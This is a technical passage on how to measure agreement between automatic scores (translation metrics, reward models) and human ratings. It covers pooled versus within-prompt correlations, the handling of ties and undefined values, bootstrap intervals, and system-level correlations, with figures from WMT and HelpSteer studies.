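DiIanni and Deutsch repeated the comparison on the 2024 competition, where the sentinels were among 26 metrics. They calculated the correlations below for English-to-German translation, with each metric's rank in brackets. XCOMET-QE is a version of XCOMET that doesn't use a reference. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, and BERTScore compares the translation with the reference using a language model's internal representations.

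| Metric | Pooled Pearson | Average within-prompt Pearson | Pairwise Difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-QE | 0.428 (3) | 0.355 (8) | 0.397 (2) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9) | 0.381 (4) | 0.322 (7) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.223 (16) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| BERTScore | 0.201 (18) | 0.229 (18) | 0.241 (15) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.196 (22) | 0.151 (23) |

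The source-only sentinel again beats BLEU and BERTScore when scores are pooled across prompts. Its scores are constant within each prompt, so its within-prompt correlation is strictly undefined and is set to zero by convention. The result held in part for other language pairs, with the sentinel's pooled correlation at 0.243 for Japanese to Chinese and 0.194 for English to Spanish.

XCOMET-QE drops from third place under pooling to eighth when correlations are computed within each prompt and averaged, but this is weaker evidence against pooling than it seems. Pairwise Difference Pearson also excludes comparisons between prompts, yet it ranks XCOMET-QE second. Most of the drop must therefore come from the average giving every prompt equal weight, which Pairwise Difference Pearson doesn't do.

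A clearer reversal appears in DiIanni and Deutsch's figures for Chinese to English in 2023. The metric prismSrc, which uses no reference, had a pooled correlation of 0.223, compared with −0.084 for eBLEU. But eBLEU had the higher average within-prompt correlation (0.219 compared with 0.078) and the higher Pairwise Difference Pearson (0.156 compared with 0.054). This is a milder form of the two-model reversal in the nine-score example, with real metrics and human scores. Both metrics were among the weakest in the competition, so the reversal would not have affected the choice of winner.

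### Testing Pairwise Difference Pearson

A developer who avoids the pooled correlation because it can mislead still has to choose between several measures that exclude comparisons across prompts. DiIanni and Deutsch argue for Pairwise Difference Pearson partly because it ranks human annotators highly. In the 2023 English-to-German data, annotators scored the translations again in two further rounds, which can be treated as two more metrics. Pairwise Difference Pearson ranked these rounds first and second among 34 entries. The average within-prompt Pearson correlation ranked them ninth and fifteenth, behind several automatic metrics, and the pooled correlation ranked them fourth and first. On this test, pooling did better than the average within-prompt correlation, even though offsets can't affect the within-prompt measure.

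The new measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson, also gives more weight to serious errors than within-prompt pairwise accuracy. DiIanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics from the annotators' marks, each counting a single type of error. In the 2024 English-to-German data, annotators marked 1,884 punctuation errors with an average penalty of 0.14 points, and 39 complete failures to translate with a penalty of 25. The pairwise accuracy, which gives credit for correctly predicted ties, ranked the punctuation metric third and the failure metric sixteenth, while Pairwise Difference Pearson ranked the punctuation metric fifteenth and the failure metric second. Across all error types, the Spearman correlation with the average penalty was 0.74 for Pairwise Difference Pearson and 0.30 for the pairwise accuracy.

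For their tests with noise, they took the human scores $Y$ as a perfect metric, damaged them to get $X_{\text{noise}}$, and measured how far each measure θ fell towards its value for randomly drawn scores $X_{\text{rand}}$:

$$\frac{\theta(Y, Y) - \theta(Y, X_{\text{noise}})}{\theta(Y, Y) - \theta(Y, X_{\text{rand}})}$$

The result is 0 if the damage has no effect and 1 if the scores look no better than random ones. Random offsets for each source change only the pooled Pearson correlation. If the offsets had the same variance as the human scores, that correlation would fall from 1 to 1/√2, giving a result of about 0.29.

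When DiIanni and Deutsch instead added separate random errors to every score, or made all of one system's scores too high or too low, the pooled correlation and Pairwise Difference Pearson suffered least. Both were more sensitive than the other measures to a single extreme score, but they consider this less serious because one can find and limit such scores before the analysis. Pairwise Difference Pearson, their new measure, thus keeps much of the pooled correlation's stability without its sensitivity to offsets, at least on translation data.

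### From translation metrics to reward models

The same algebra applies to reward models, but the direction of the effect may differ. XCOMET, MetricX and the sentinels learned from scores for individual translations, so a wrong level for a source sentence increased their training loss. Their levels therefore tend to follow the human scores and raise the pooled correlation. Bradley-Terry training does not penalize wrong levels, so its levels may raise or lower the pooled correlation. Reward models trained on ratings are closer to the translation metrics in this respect.

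Older metrics that only measure overlap with a reference are a better parallel for preference training, because their developers didn't fit the levels to human scores. For Chinese-to-English translation in 2023, chrF, which compares sequences of characters, had a pooled correlation of 0.063 and an average within-prompt correlation of 0.263. MetricX-23 showed the opposite order, with 0.625 pooled and 0.373 within prompts. The parallel is imperfect because chrF's levels come from a fixed formula and don't change with a random seed.

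The same bias can raise pooled correlation in one setting and lower it in the other. Human scores for translations fall with length, so a metric that gives long translations lower scores gains pooled correlation. On HelpSteer, the scorers also gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, but human ratings hardly fell with prompt length. The bias there adds variance to the scores with little or no matching difference in the ratings, which lowers the pooled correlation.

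A developer can apply the sentinel idea by training a model to predict human ratings from the prompt alone and reporting its pooled correlation as a baseline. Such a model gives every response to the same prompt the same score. Even if it predicted the expected rating for every prompt exactly, its pooled Pearson correlation would be at most the square root of the ratings' between-prompt share. With the share of 0.26 measured on HelpSteer, this limit is 0.51, so a prompt-only model could in principle reach a correlation of 0.5, which would look like a good result. On HelpSteer2, where the share is about zero, the limit is also about zero, and a reward model could reach 0.5 only by distinguishing between responses to the same prompt.

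## Averaging correlations prompt by prompt: small groups, ties and uncertainty

Computing a correlation separately for each prompt removes the offsets, but each calculation then uses only four responses on HelpSteer and two on HelpSteer2. Groups this small limit the values a correlation can take, and ties can leave it undefined.

### Two or four responses per prompt

If a prompt has only two responses, and they differ in both score and rating, Kendall's τ for that prompt is either +1 or −1. The average τ over such prompts is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 70% gives an average τ of 0.40. Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients are also +1 or −1, because two points always lie on a straight line, so the choice of coefficient makes no difference.

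With four untied responses, Spearman's formula becomes ρ = 1 − Σd²/10. The sum of squared rank differences is always an even number between 0 and 20, so ρ can take only eleven values, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.2. A high correlation on a single prompt is weak evidence that a reward model ranks responses well, because four of the 24 possible orders give 0.8 or more, and a model that scored at random would reach that level on one prompt in six.

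If scores and ratings are unrelated, Spearman's coefficient for N responses has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or 0.58 for four. Averaging over M prompts reduces this to a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M(N-1)}}$$

which is about 0.026 for 500 prompts with four responses each. A developer who spent the same 2,000 ratings on 1,000 prompts with two responses each would get 0.032. A single correlation over 2,000 independent responses would have a standard error of 0.022, so the small groups cost rather little precision once there are hundreds of them.

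A less obvious problem is that the average Spearman correlation depends on the size of the groups. Let τ and ρ be the Kendall and Spearman correlations that one would find with unlimited responses to a prompt. With only N responses, drawn independently and without ties, the expected Spearman correlation is

$$\frac{3\tau + (N-2)\rho}{N+1}$$

Suppose that scores and ratings within a prompt are normally distributed with a Pearson correlation of 0.5.

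| Responses per prompt | Expected Spearman | Expected Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.48 | 0.33 |

A reward model could thus appear to do better on HelpSteer than on HelpSteer2 just because HelpSteer has more responses per prompt. Kendall's coefficient doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing results across data sets.

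### Ties and the variants of Kendall's coefficient

Ties are common in human scores. In the English-to-German data from the 2022 WMT competition, Deutsch and colleagues found equal human scores for 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Automatic metrics vary widely in how often they tie. Metric-X, which outputs a continuous score, tied on 0.7% of pairs, whereas GPT-4, when prompted for a quality score, tied on 69.6%. Reward models also rarely tie, but language-model judges often do. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 tied on two thirds of same-prompt pairs.

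Kendall's coefficient has several variants that treat ties differently, and WMT has switched between them. Deutsch and colleagues compare the variants using two metrics that score six translations, which humans rated 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, counting the six correctly predicted ties. The second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders all nine untied pairs correctly but misses all six ties. In the formulas, $T_s$ and $T_h$ again count pairs that tie on the score only or the rating only, and $T_{sh}$ counts pairs that tie on both.

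| Variant | Formula | Used at WMT | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | (C − D) / all pairs | Never | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| $\tau_b$ | $(C-D)/\sqrt{(C+D+T_s)(C+D+T_h)}$ | 2021–2022 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| $\tau_{10}$ | $(C-D-T_s)/(C+D+T_s)$ | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| $\tau_{13}$ | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | 2013 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| $\tau_{14}$ | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_s)$ | 2014–2016 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
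| Accuracy with tie credit | $(C+T_{sh})$ / all pairs | From 2023 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The first metric does not score clearly higher than the second under any of the five versions of τ, and the second gets a perfect result under three. This may be a fault, depending on whether the four equal human scores mean equal quality.

The variants can also rank metrics very differently. On the 2022 English-to-German data, the GPT-4 prompt came first of 18 under $\tau_b$ and fifteenth under $\tau_{10}$, which counts a tied score as a mistake. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors and converts them into a score, had a $\tau_{10}$ of −0.459. Breaking its ties at random raised this to about 0.15, although random choices add no information about quality.

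Another drawback of $\tau_b$ is that coarse ratings limit the value a reward model with continuous scores can reach. Suppose people rate four responses 3, 3, 3 and 4, and a reward model gives four different scores, with the highest going to the best response. The model correctly orders every pair with different ratings, but its $\tau_b$ is only 3/√(3 × 6) ≈ 0.71, because its scores differ where the ratings tie. A judge that graded the responses 3, 3, 3 and 4 would get 1. Spearman's coefficient has the same drawback.

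### Prompts with no defined correlation

If a prompt's scores are all equal, or its ratings are, then $\tau_b$, Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero. Software usually returns "NaN" (not a number), and evaluators usually leave the prompt out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues call this the NaN problem.

They showed that one can exploit it by rounding. They divided the range of Metric-X's scores into equal-width intervals and replaced each score with its interval's number. Translations of similar quality tend to get similar scores, so with few intervals, all translations of some sources ended up with the same number. These sources, mostly ones on which the metric had to make difficult distinctions, dropped out of the calculation. The average $\tau_b$ over the remaining sources rose substantially, even though rounding had only removed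 information.

The problem had also affected real rankings. On the 2022 data, MaTESe's average $\tau_b$ was 0.281 and Metric-X's was 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 sources, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sources where both had a defined correlation, Metric-X averaged 0.296, higher than MaTESe.

Deutsch and colleagues object to counting every undefined correlation as zero, because this penalises a metric for giving equal scores to translations that people also rated equally. Treating the two causes of undefined correlations separately avoids most of this objection. If all the human ratings for a prompt are equal, the correlation is undefined for every reward model, so leaving the prompt out favours none of them. If the ratings differ but a model scores every response equally, zero is a reasonable value, because best-of-n sampling with that model would have to choose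 at random.

### Credit for correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing τ with the accuracy in the last row of the table above, which counts a pair as correct if the metric orders it correctly or correctly predicts a tie. It is defined for every prompt, but it puts metrics with continuous scores at a disadvantage because they almost never produce ties. To correct for this, Deutsch and colleagues add tie calibration, which searches for the threshold ε that gives the highest accuracy when score differences below ε count as ties.

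The threshold is fitted on the same data used to compute the final result, and it doesn't always transfer to new data. When Deutsch and colleagues chose it on the 2021 data and applied it to the 2022 data, or the reverse, the accuracy of the metric BLEURT-20 changed by only about 2% for English to German. For Chinese to English, the threshold did not transfer, probably because 23% of pairs had equal human scores in one year and 41% in the other. Deutsch and colleagues argue that fitting the threshold on the test set is still fair if it is done for every metric.

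Perrella and colleagues disagree. They found that WMT's method favours metrics with continuous scores, and they recommend against calibrating ties on the test set. One likely reason for the bias is that continuous scores allow thousands of possible thresholds, while a judge that uses 20 grades allows only a few. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), a later paper on evaluating translation metrics, cites their work as evidence that tie calibration is unreliable and needs further study.

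The calibrated accuracy also has a high floor. With a large enough threshold, every pair counts as a tie, so no metric can score below the share of pairs with equal human ratings. On the 2022 English-to-German data, a metric that gave every translation the same score had an accuracy of 0.534, while the best real metric had 0.605. The metric REUSE, whose $\tau_b$ was slightly negative, also scored 0.534.

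Credit for ties makes sense only if equal ratings mean equal quality. Deutsch and colleagues rely on detailed error annotations by professional translators, and Gao and colleagues caution that ties on a coarse scale, such as 1 to 5, may be less trustworthy. Two responses that a HelpSteer annotator rated 3 could easily differ in quality. For such data it is safer to leave out pairs with equal ratings and to count a tie between scores as half correct, which is the expected result of choosing at random. Twice this accuracy minus one still gives a form of τ, namely $\tau_{14}$. Landesberg also reports a figure for GPT-5 with ties counted as half correct, which was 55.2%, compared with 67.6% when the ties were left out.

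### How to combine the prompts

Even when every prompt's correlation is defined, the average depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Consider two prompts with four responses each. For the first prompt, people rate the responses 3, 3, 3 and 4, and a reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3. For the second, people rate the responses 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the model scores them 2, 1, 0 and 3.

| Method | First prompt | Second prompt | Combined |
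|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, equal weight per prompt | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, equal weight per pair | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Average Spearman | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Pearson on pooled within-prompt ranks | | | 0.45 |
| Average Pearson | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Pearson on pooled centred values | | | 0.24 |

Weighting every pair equally gives the second prompt twice the weight of the first, because it has six pairs with different ratings and the first has three. The imbalance is larger if prompts have different numbers of responses, since eight responses form 28 pairs and two form only one. Weighting every prompt equally suits a developer who wants to know how the reward model will do on a typical user's request, but it makes the average noisier because a prompt with one informative pair counts as much as a prompt with 28.

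Centring the values and pooling them gives by far the lowest result, because the second prompt's ratings are much more spread out and dominate the calculation. Pairwise Difference Pearson also gives 0.24 here. There is a case for this weighting, since choosing a response rated 0 over one rated 4 does more harm than choosing one rated 3 over one rated 4. But prompts with widely spread scores also count for more, even if their responses differ no more in quality. Measuring the share of the possible gain that best-of-n sampling achieves avoids this problem, because it weights mistakes by the difference in ratings and uses the scores only to pick a response.

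Pooling the within-prompt ranks is a compromise between these methods. It is also the simplest version of the within-cluster Spearman correlation that Tu and colleagues define for clustered data. Each value is replaced by its position in the distribution for its own cluster, which here means its own prompt:

$$\hat{\gamma}_w = \operatorname{corr}_{i,j}\big(F^*_{s,i}(s_{ij}),\; F^*_{h,i}(h_{ij})\big)$$

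Here $F^*_{s,i}(s)$ is the share of scores for prompt i that are below s, plus half the share equal to s, and $F^*_{h,i}$ is the same for the ratings. Tu and colleagues let the user give equal weight to each cluster or to each observation. They weighted women equally for the blood counts, where each woman had 1 to 54 measurements, and couples equally for the survey of couples at 24 clinics.

A prompt whose scores are all equal stays in this calculation. It adds nothing to the covariance, but its ratings still add to the variance in the denominator. Suppose a judge ranks the responses perfectly for half the prompts and, for each of the other prompts, gives every response the same score, while the ratings never tie. Leaving out the prompts with undefined correlations gives an average of 1, counting them as zero gives 0.5, and pooling the ranks gives 0.71.

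Tu and colleagues warn that this nonparametric form, which uses only the observed values in each cluster, can be unstable when clusters are small. They recommend a semiparametric form, which assumes that a single increasing transformation would give all clusters the same distribution apart from a shift. This form estimates the transformation and the shifts from all clusters together, then calculates each value's position in its cluster's estimated distribution. With four responses and no ties, the nonparametric form can give only four positions, whereas the semiparametric form can also reflect how far ahead of the others the top response is.

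In simulations by Tu and colleagues, the semiparametric estimate had little bias even with only two or five observations per cluster, except when there were also only two clusters. This matters for reward models because the nonparametric estimate, like the average Spearman correlation, shrinks when groups are small. However, the semiparametric method assumes that scores have a common shape across prompts. This assumption fails if scores are more spread out on some prompts than on others, which Bradley-Terry training tends to cause. Offsets can also change the estimate slightly, since the method estimates the transformation from the order of all scores in the pool. The semiparametric estimate is therefore useful as a check on the simpler figures, and Tu and colleagues provide it in the R package rankCorr.

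### The difficulty of the comparisons

Within-prompt results also depend on how much the compared responses differ, as they did when Landesberg added deliberately bad ones. Suppose a score equals a response's true quality plus an independent error, and each has a variance of 1 within a prompt. The within-prompt correlation between score and true quality is then √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. If the responses are more alike, with half the standard deviation in quality, the correlation falls to √(0.25/1.25) ≈ 0.45, even though the reward model's errors are no larger.

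Landesberg found that GPT-5, when comparing two responses side by side, was right in 66.3% of cases where the reference scores were close and in 94.1% where they were far apart.

In many evaluation sets, the responses to a prompt come from several language models of different strength, so a reward model can do well by recognising the stronger model's style. In best-of-n sampling, all candidates usually come from the same model, which removes this cue. Landesberg tested candidates from a single model in a pilot with 24 prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but choosing by score achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. Although 24 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, the result is a reason to test a reward model on candidates from the model it will be used with.

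### Intervals from resampled prompts

Confidence intervals for these measures usually come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data at random and records how much the result varies. For within-prompt measures, the bootstrap should draw whole prompts, with replacement, and keep all the responses to each. Drawing single responses would leave some prompts with one response and others with several copies of the same one. It would also treat responses to the same prompt as independent, even though they share a topic, a difficulty and often an annotator.

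Counting pairs as independent observations is a similar mistake. Four responses form six pairs, and each response appears in three of them, so the pairs are not independent. For a reward model that scores at random on 500 prompts with four responses each, assuming independence gives τ a standard error of 1/√3000 ≈ 0.018. The correct value is 0.022, about 20% larger.

Landesberg's interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for GPT-5's within-prompt correlation comes from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the 5,000 prompts. With 500 prompts, the interval would be about √10 times as wide, roughly 0.17 to 0.37. A simple average of per-prompt values doesn't require resampling, because its standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Pooled measures, such as the centred correlation, need resampling or a formula like those in Tu and colleagues' package.

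A comparison of two reward models should use the same resampled prompts for both and record the difference each time. Suppose models A and B have average correlations of 0.45 and 0.40 over 500 prompts, and the per-prompt values have a standard deviation of 0.5 for each model. Each average has a 95% interval of ±0.044, so the two intervals overlap. But if the models tend to do well on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.6 between their per-prompt values, the difference has a standard error of 0.020 and a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes zero. Treating the two averages as independent would give a standard error of 0.032 and an interval that includes zero.

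Gao and colleagues use a permutation test instead. It randomly swaps the two metrics' scores for about half of the individual outputs, recalculates the difference between their correlations, and counts how often the new difference is larger than the observed one. If two reward models have different scales and offsets, mixing their scores within a prompt would make the ranking meaningless. Swapping all the scores for a prompt together avoids this.

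The intervals from both methods describe only how the result would vary with other prompts of the same kind, for one trained model and one set of ratings. Pairwise accuracy also varied with the random seed in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training runs, so a claim about a training method needs several runs.

### A procedure for 500 prompts with four responses each

1. Record the reward model's scores at full precision. Rounding creates ties and can make prompts drop out.
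2. Set aside the prompts whose four ratings are all equal, and note how many there are. This set is the same for every reward model.
3. For each remaining prompt, take the pairs with different ratings. Count a pair as 1 if the scores are in the right order, 0.5 if they are equal and 0 otherwise, and divide the total by the number of pairs. For ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4 and scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, four of the five pairs are in the right order, so the accuracy is 0.8.
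4. Average these accuracies over prompts. To express the result as a Kendall correlation, double it and subtract one, which turns 0.8 into 0.6.
5. Calculate the centred Pearson correlation as a second figure. If it is much lower than the first, look for mistakes on the prompts with the most widely spread ratings or scores.
6. Draw 500 prompts with replacement from the full set, including those set aside in step 2, and repeat steps 2 to 5. Do this at least 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each figure as its 95% interval. If some prompts are near-copies of each other, draw them as a group.
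7. For a second reward model, use the same draws and calculate the interval for the difference. With 500 prompts, differences in τ below about 0.04 will usually be too small to detect.
8. Report the accuracy separately for pairs whose ratings differ by one point and for those that differ by more, along with the share of tied scores, the number of prompts set aside and the source of the responses.

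## Correlating the average scores of whole systems

The system-level correlation uses each system's average score as one data point. Averaging removes most of the random error in single scores. It can also remove the offsets, but only if all systems answer the same prompts.

### Offsets cancel in a balanced design

Let $c_i$ be the offset for prompt i. If every system answers all M prompts, the average score of system j becomes

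$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(s_{ij}+c_i) = \bar{s}_{\cdot j} + \bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average offset. It has no index j, so every system's average shifts by the same amount. The differences between the averages stay the same, and so do Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients.

If the systems answer different prompts, each system's average score includes the average offset of the prompts it answered. In the nine-score example, with offsets of 20, 10 and 0 as before, suppose A answers only prompts 1 and 2, B answers 1 and 3, and C answers 2 and 3.

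| System | Prompts answered | Average rating | Average offset | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

The system-level correlation falls from +1 to −1, although the reward model still orders the responses to every prompt correctly.

The damage is smaller if each system answers many randomly chosen prompts, because the average offsets then differ only by chance, but the comparison is still noisier than with shared prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi prove that, with L prompts per system, using separate prompts instead of shared ones increases the variance of the difference between two systems' averages by 2/L times the covariance of their scores on the same prompt. On their six translation data sets, the average increase for human ratings ranged from 16% to 181%. For reward scores, the covariance is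 roughly the between-prompt variance, so if that makes up a share $\rho_I$ of the total variance, the increase is about $\rho_I/(1-\rho_I)$. The shares of 0.34 to 0.64 measured on HelpSteer2 would give increases of 52% to 178%.

If the prompts are not random, for instance because one system mostly answers coding questions, adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help.

### Repairing an unbalanced comparison

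The simplest fix is to compare systems only on prompts they share. In the example, B beats A on prompt 1 (22 to 21), C beats A on prompt 2 (16 to 14) and C beats B on prompt 3 (9 to 8), so the order is correct again. Each pair of systems needs a separate comparison because no prompt has answers from all three.

One can also subtract each prompt's average from its scores before averaging by system. A, B and C then get −0.75, 0 and +0.75, and centring the human ratings gives the same values. But a prompt's average depends on which systems answered it, so a system that mostly shares prompts with strong systems looks weaker than it is. Suppose that systems W, X, Y and Z always score 1, 2, 3 and 4, apart from an offset for each prompt. W and X share two prompts, X and Y share one, and Y and Z share two. After centring, X averages +0.17 and Y, the better system, averages −0.17.

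Fitting prompt and system effects together avoids this problem. The model is

$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j + \text{error}$$

where $a_i$ absorbs the prompt's offset and $b_j$ is the system's level. Least squares, applied to all the available scores at once, puts W, X, Y and Z in the right order with gaps of 1. As with the graph of responses and votes, a chain of shared prompts has to connect the systems, since otherwise each separate group has its own free constant. The method also assumes that a prompt shifts all systems' scores equally, so it doesn't correct differences in scale between prompts.

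### Why system-level correlations are usually higher

Suppose that a human rating is the system's quality plus some variation specific to the response, and that a reward model's score is the same quality plus an error unrelated to that variation. Let quality have variance $\sigma_q^2$ across systems, and let the variation and the error each have variance $\sigma_e^2$. Averaging over M prompts divides $\sigma_e^2$ by M, so in a balanced design the correlation is

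$$r_M = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/M}$$

The table uses $\sigma_q^2 = 0.1$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, with normal distributions and many systems.

| Prompts averaged | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 86% |
| 500 | 0.98 | 94% |

The first row is the within-prompt result, which is barely better than guessing. When its scores are averaged over 500 prompts, the same reward model ranks the systems almost perfectly. The scores reflect only which system tends to write better responses, so using them for best-of-n sampling from a single system would be no better than choosing at random.

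Real reward models can come close to this. Frick and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on their Chatbot Arena votes, in which each of the 20 language models appears about 1,600 times. It agreed with only 56.6% of the votes, the lowest accuracy of any reward model they tested. Yet the ranking of language models derived from its choices had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, the highest of any reward model. (Offsets couldn't affect this ranking despite the unbalanced design, because each choice compares two scores under one prompt.)

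Averaging does not remove errors that favour particular systems. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel agreed with 59.8% of the votes, more than the Skywork model did, but its Spearman correlation over the 20 language models was only 0.34. It agreed with just 6.1% of the votes in which people preferred the shorter response, so it evidently picks the longer one almost every time. Models that write long responses gain from this on every prompt, so adding more prompts does not cancel it out.

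The gap between the two levels is an old finding in machine translation. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (Wei, 2019) cites the 2018 WMT results for translation into English, in which BLEU correlated above 0.9 with human scores at the system level but below 0.5 at the segment level. Wei suggests that a metric may distinguish quality in only part of the range. In Wei's own analysis of Chinese-to-English translations, BLEU separated good translations from the rest but gave similar scores to average and bad ones. When scores are averaged over a whole test set, separating out the good translations is enough to give a higher score to the system that produces more of them.

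The best metric for comparing whole systems can be a poor choice for comparing individual translations, and vice versa. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at the system level, but older metrics that use a human reference beat them at the segment level. The segment-level measure was within-prompt accuracy with credit for ties. Perrella and colleagues found that this measure may put judges with coarse scores at a disadvantage, so it could account for some of the gap.

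### Few systems, and outliers among them

A study with thousands of responses may include only ten systems, which gives only ten data points for a system-level correlation. More prompts make each system's average more precise but don't add data points. If the system-level Pearson correlation is 0.90, the usual approximate 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98 with ten systems and from 0.76 to 0.96 with twenty.

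Wei recommends using at least five systems because five is the smallest number that can give a significant correlation. For rank coefficients, this follows from counting the possible orders. A random ranking exactly matches or reverses the human one 1 time in 12 with four systems and 1 time in 60 with five.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed how unstable correlations can be when computed from only a few systems. They sorted the German-to-English systems of the 2019 WMT competition by human score and computed correlations for four neighbouring systems at a time. BLEU's correlation was +1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. The competition's organisers had seen correlations fall when they kept only the best systems, which suggested that metrics fail on high-quality translations. Mathur and colleagues argue that there were too few systems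 to conclude this.

A single system far from the others can also dominate Pearson's coefficient. In a group of 22 systems, an outlier is in only 21 of the 231 pairs. But if it is ten times as far from the other systems as they are from each other, in both score and rating, each of its pairs counts about 100 times as much as a pair without it. A metric can then get a high correlation by doing little more than separating the outlier from the rest.

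To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measure how far each system's human score lies from the median, and divide that distance by 1.483 times the median of all the distances. They remove systems for which the result exceeds 2.5, whether the score is above or below the median. They use only the human scores, because a system that looks unusual only when its metric score is compared with its human score may reveal a real error in the metric.

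The table shows Pearson correlations from the 2019 competition. YiSi-1 compares the meaning of a translation with that of a reference, while YiSi-2 compares it with that of the source text.

| Languages and metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German, YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to German, YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Russian, YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
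| Gujarati to English, BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English to German, YiSi-2's correlation was strong across all 22 systems, but removing two outliers eliminated it. For English to Russian, an outlier lowered YiSi-2's correlation because the metric gave a very high score to a poor system. For Gujarati to English, removing the outlier hides a mistake that BLEU made, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

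### Soft pairwise accuracy

Rank coefficients limit the influence of outliers, but they heavily penalize reversing two nearly equal systems, even when the human order is itself wrong. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) separates the true difference between two systems from the difference observed in a finite sample of ratings, and notes that a metric's errors can be measured only against these noisy human labels. For example, if two systems truly differ by 0.1 points, and the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of 1.4 across prompts, then 200 rated prompts give the wrong order about 16% of the time. In those cases, a reward model that ranked the two systems correctly would be marked wrong.

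*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduces soft pairwise accuracy to deal with such uncertain pairs. For two systems j and k, one takes the difference between their ratings on each prompt, flips the signs of these differences at random many times, and records how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. This gives a p-value $p^{H}_{jk}$, which is near 0 if people clearly prefer system j and near 1 if they clearly prefer system k. The same test on the automatic scores gives $p^{S}_{jk}$, and the measure is

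$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{j<k}\Big(1 - \big|p^{H}_{jk} - p^{S}_{jk}\big|\Big)$$

These invented cases compare it with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which counts only whether the order is right.

| p-value from ratings | p-value from scores | Ordinary accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |

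If a metric and human raters rank two systems in opposite orders, the penalty is small when the difference is uncertain in both sets of scores. The metric is also penalized if its scores show a clear difference between systems that people rate almost the same. An offset shared by all the scores for a prompt cancels out, because the test uses differences between scores for the same prompt.

WMT used soft pairwise accuracy as its system-level measure in 2024 and 2025. According to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, it is more stable than ordinary pairwise accuracy when the number of systems or of annotations per system changes, and it distinguishes between more metrics. It also avoids ties between metrics, which are common with ordinary pairwise accuracy because a few systems form few pairs. Kendall's coefficient carries the same information as pairwise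 accuracy when no two systems have the same score. For English to German in 2022, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that it took only 14 different values for 31 metrics, while soft pairwise accuracy took 31.

They regard soft pairwise accuracy as a heuristic, because a p-value measures neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better. The measure also depends on the number of prompts. With a large enough test set, nearly all p-values approach 0 or 1, and soft pairwise accuracy approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy.

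### Combining human ratings with automatic scores

All these measures treat the automatic score as a replacement for human ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show why this is risky, using GEMBA, which prompts a language model for a quality score. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems from GEMBA's scores alone, the intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% contained the difference in human ratings.

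Their alternative is prediction-powered evaluation, which corrects a small set of human ratings with a large set of automatic scores. Suppose people rate two systems' responses to L prompts, and the metric scores these responses and those to U further prompts. Let $\bar{d}_L$ be the average difference in ratings, and let $\bar{f}_L$ and $\bar{f}_U$ be the average differences in scores on the two sets of prompts. The estimate is

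$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_L + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_U - \bar{f}_L)$$

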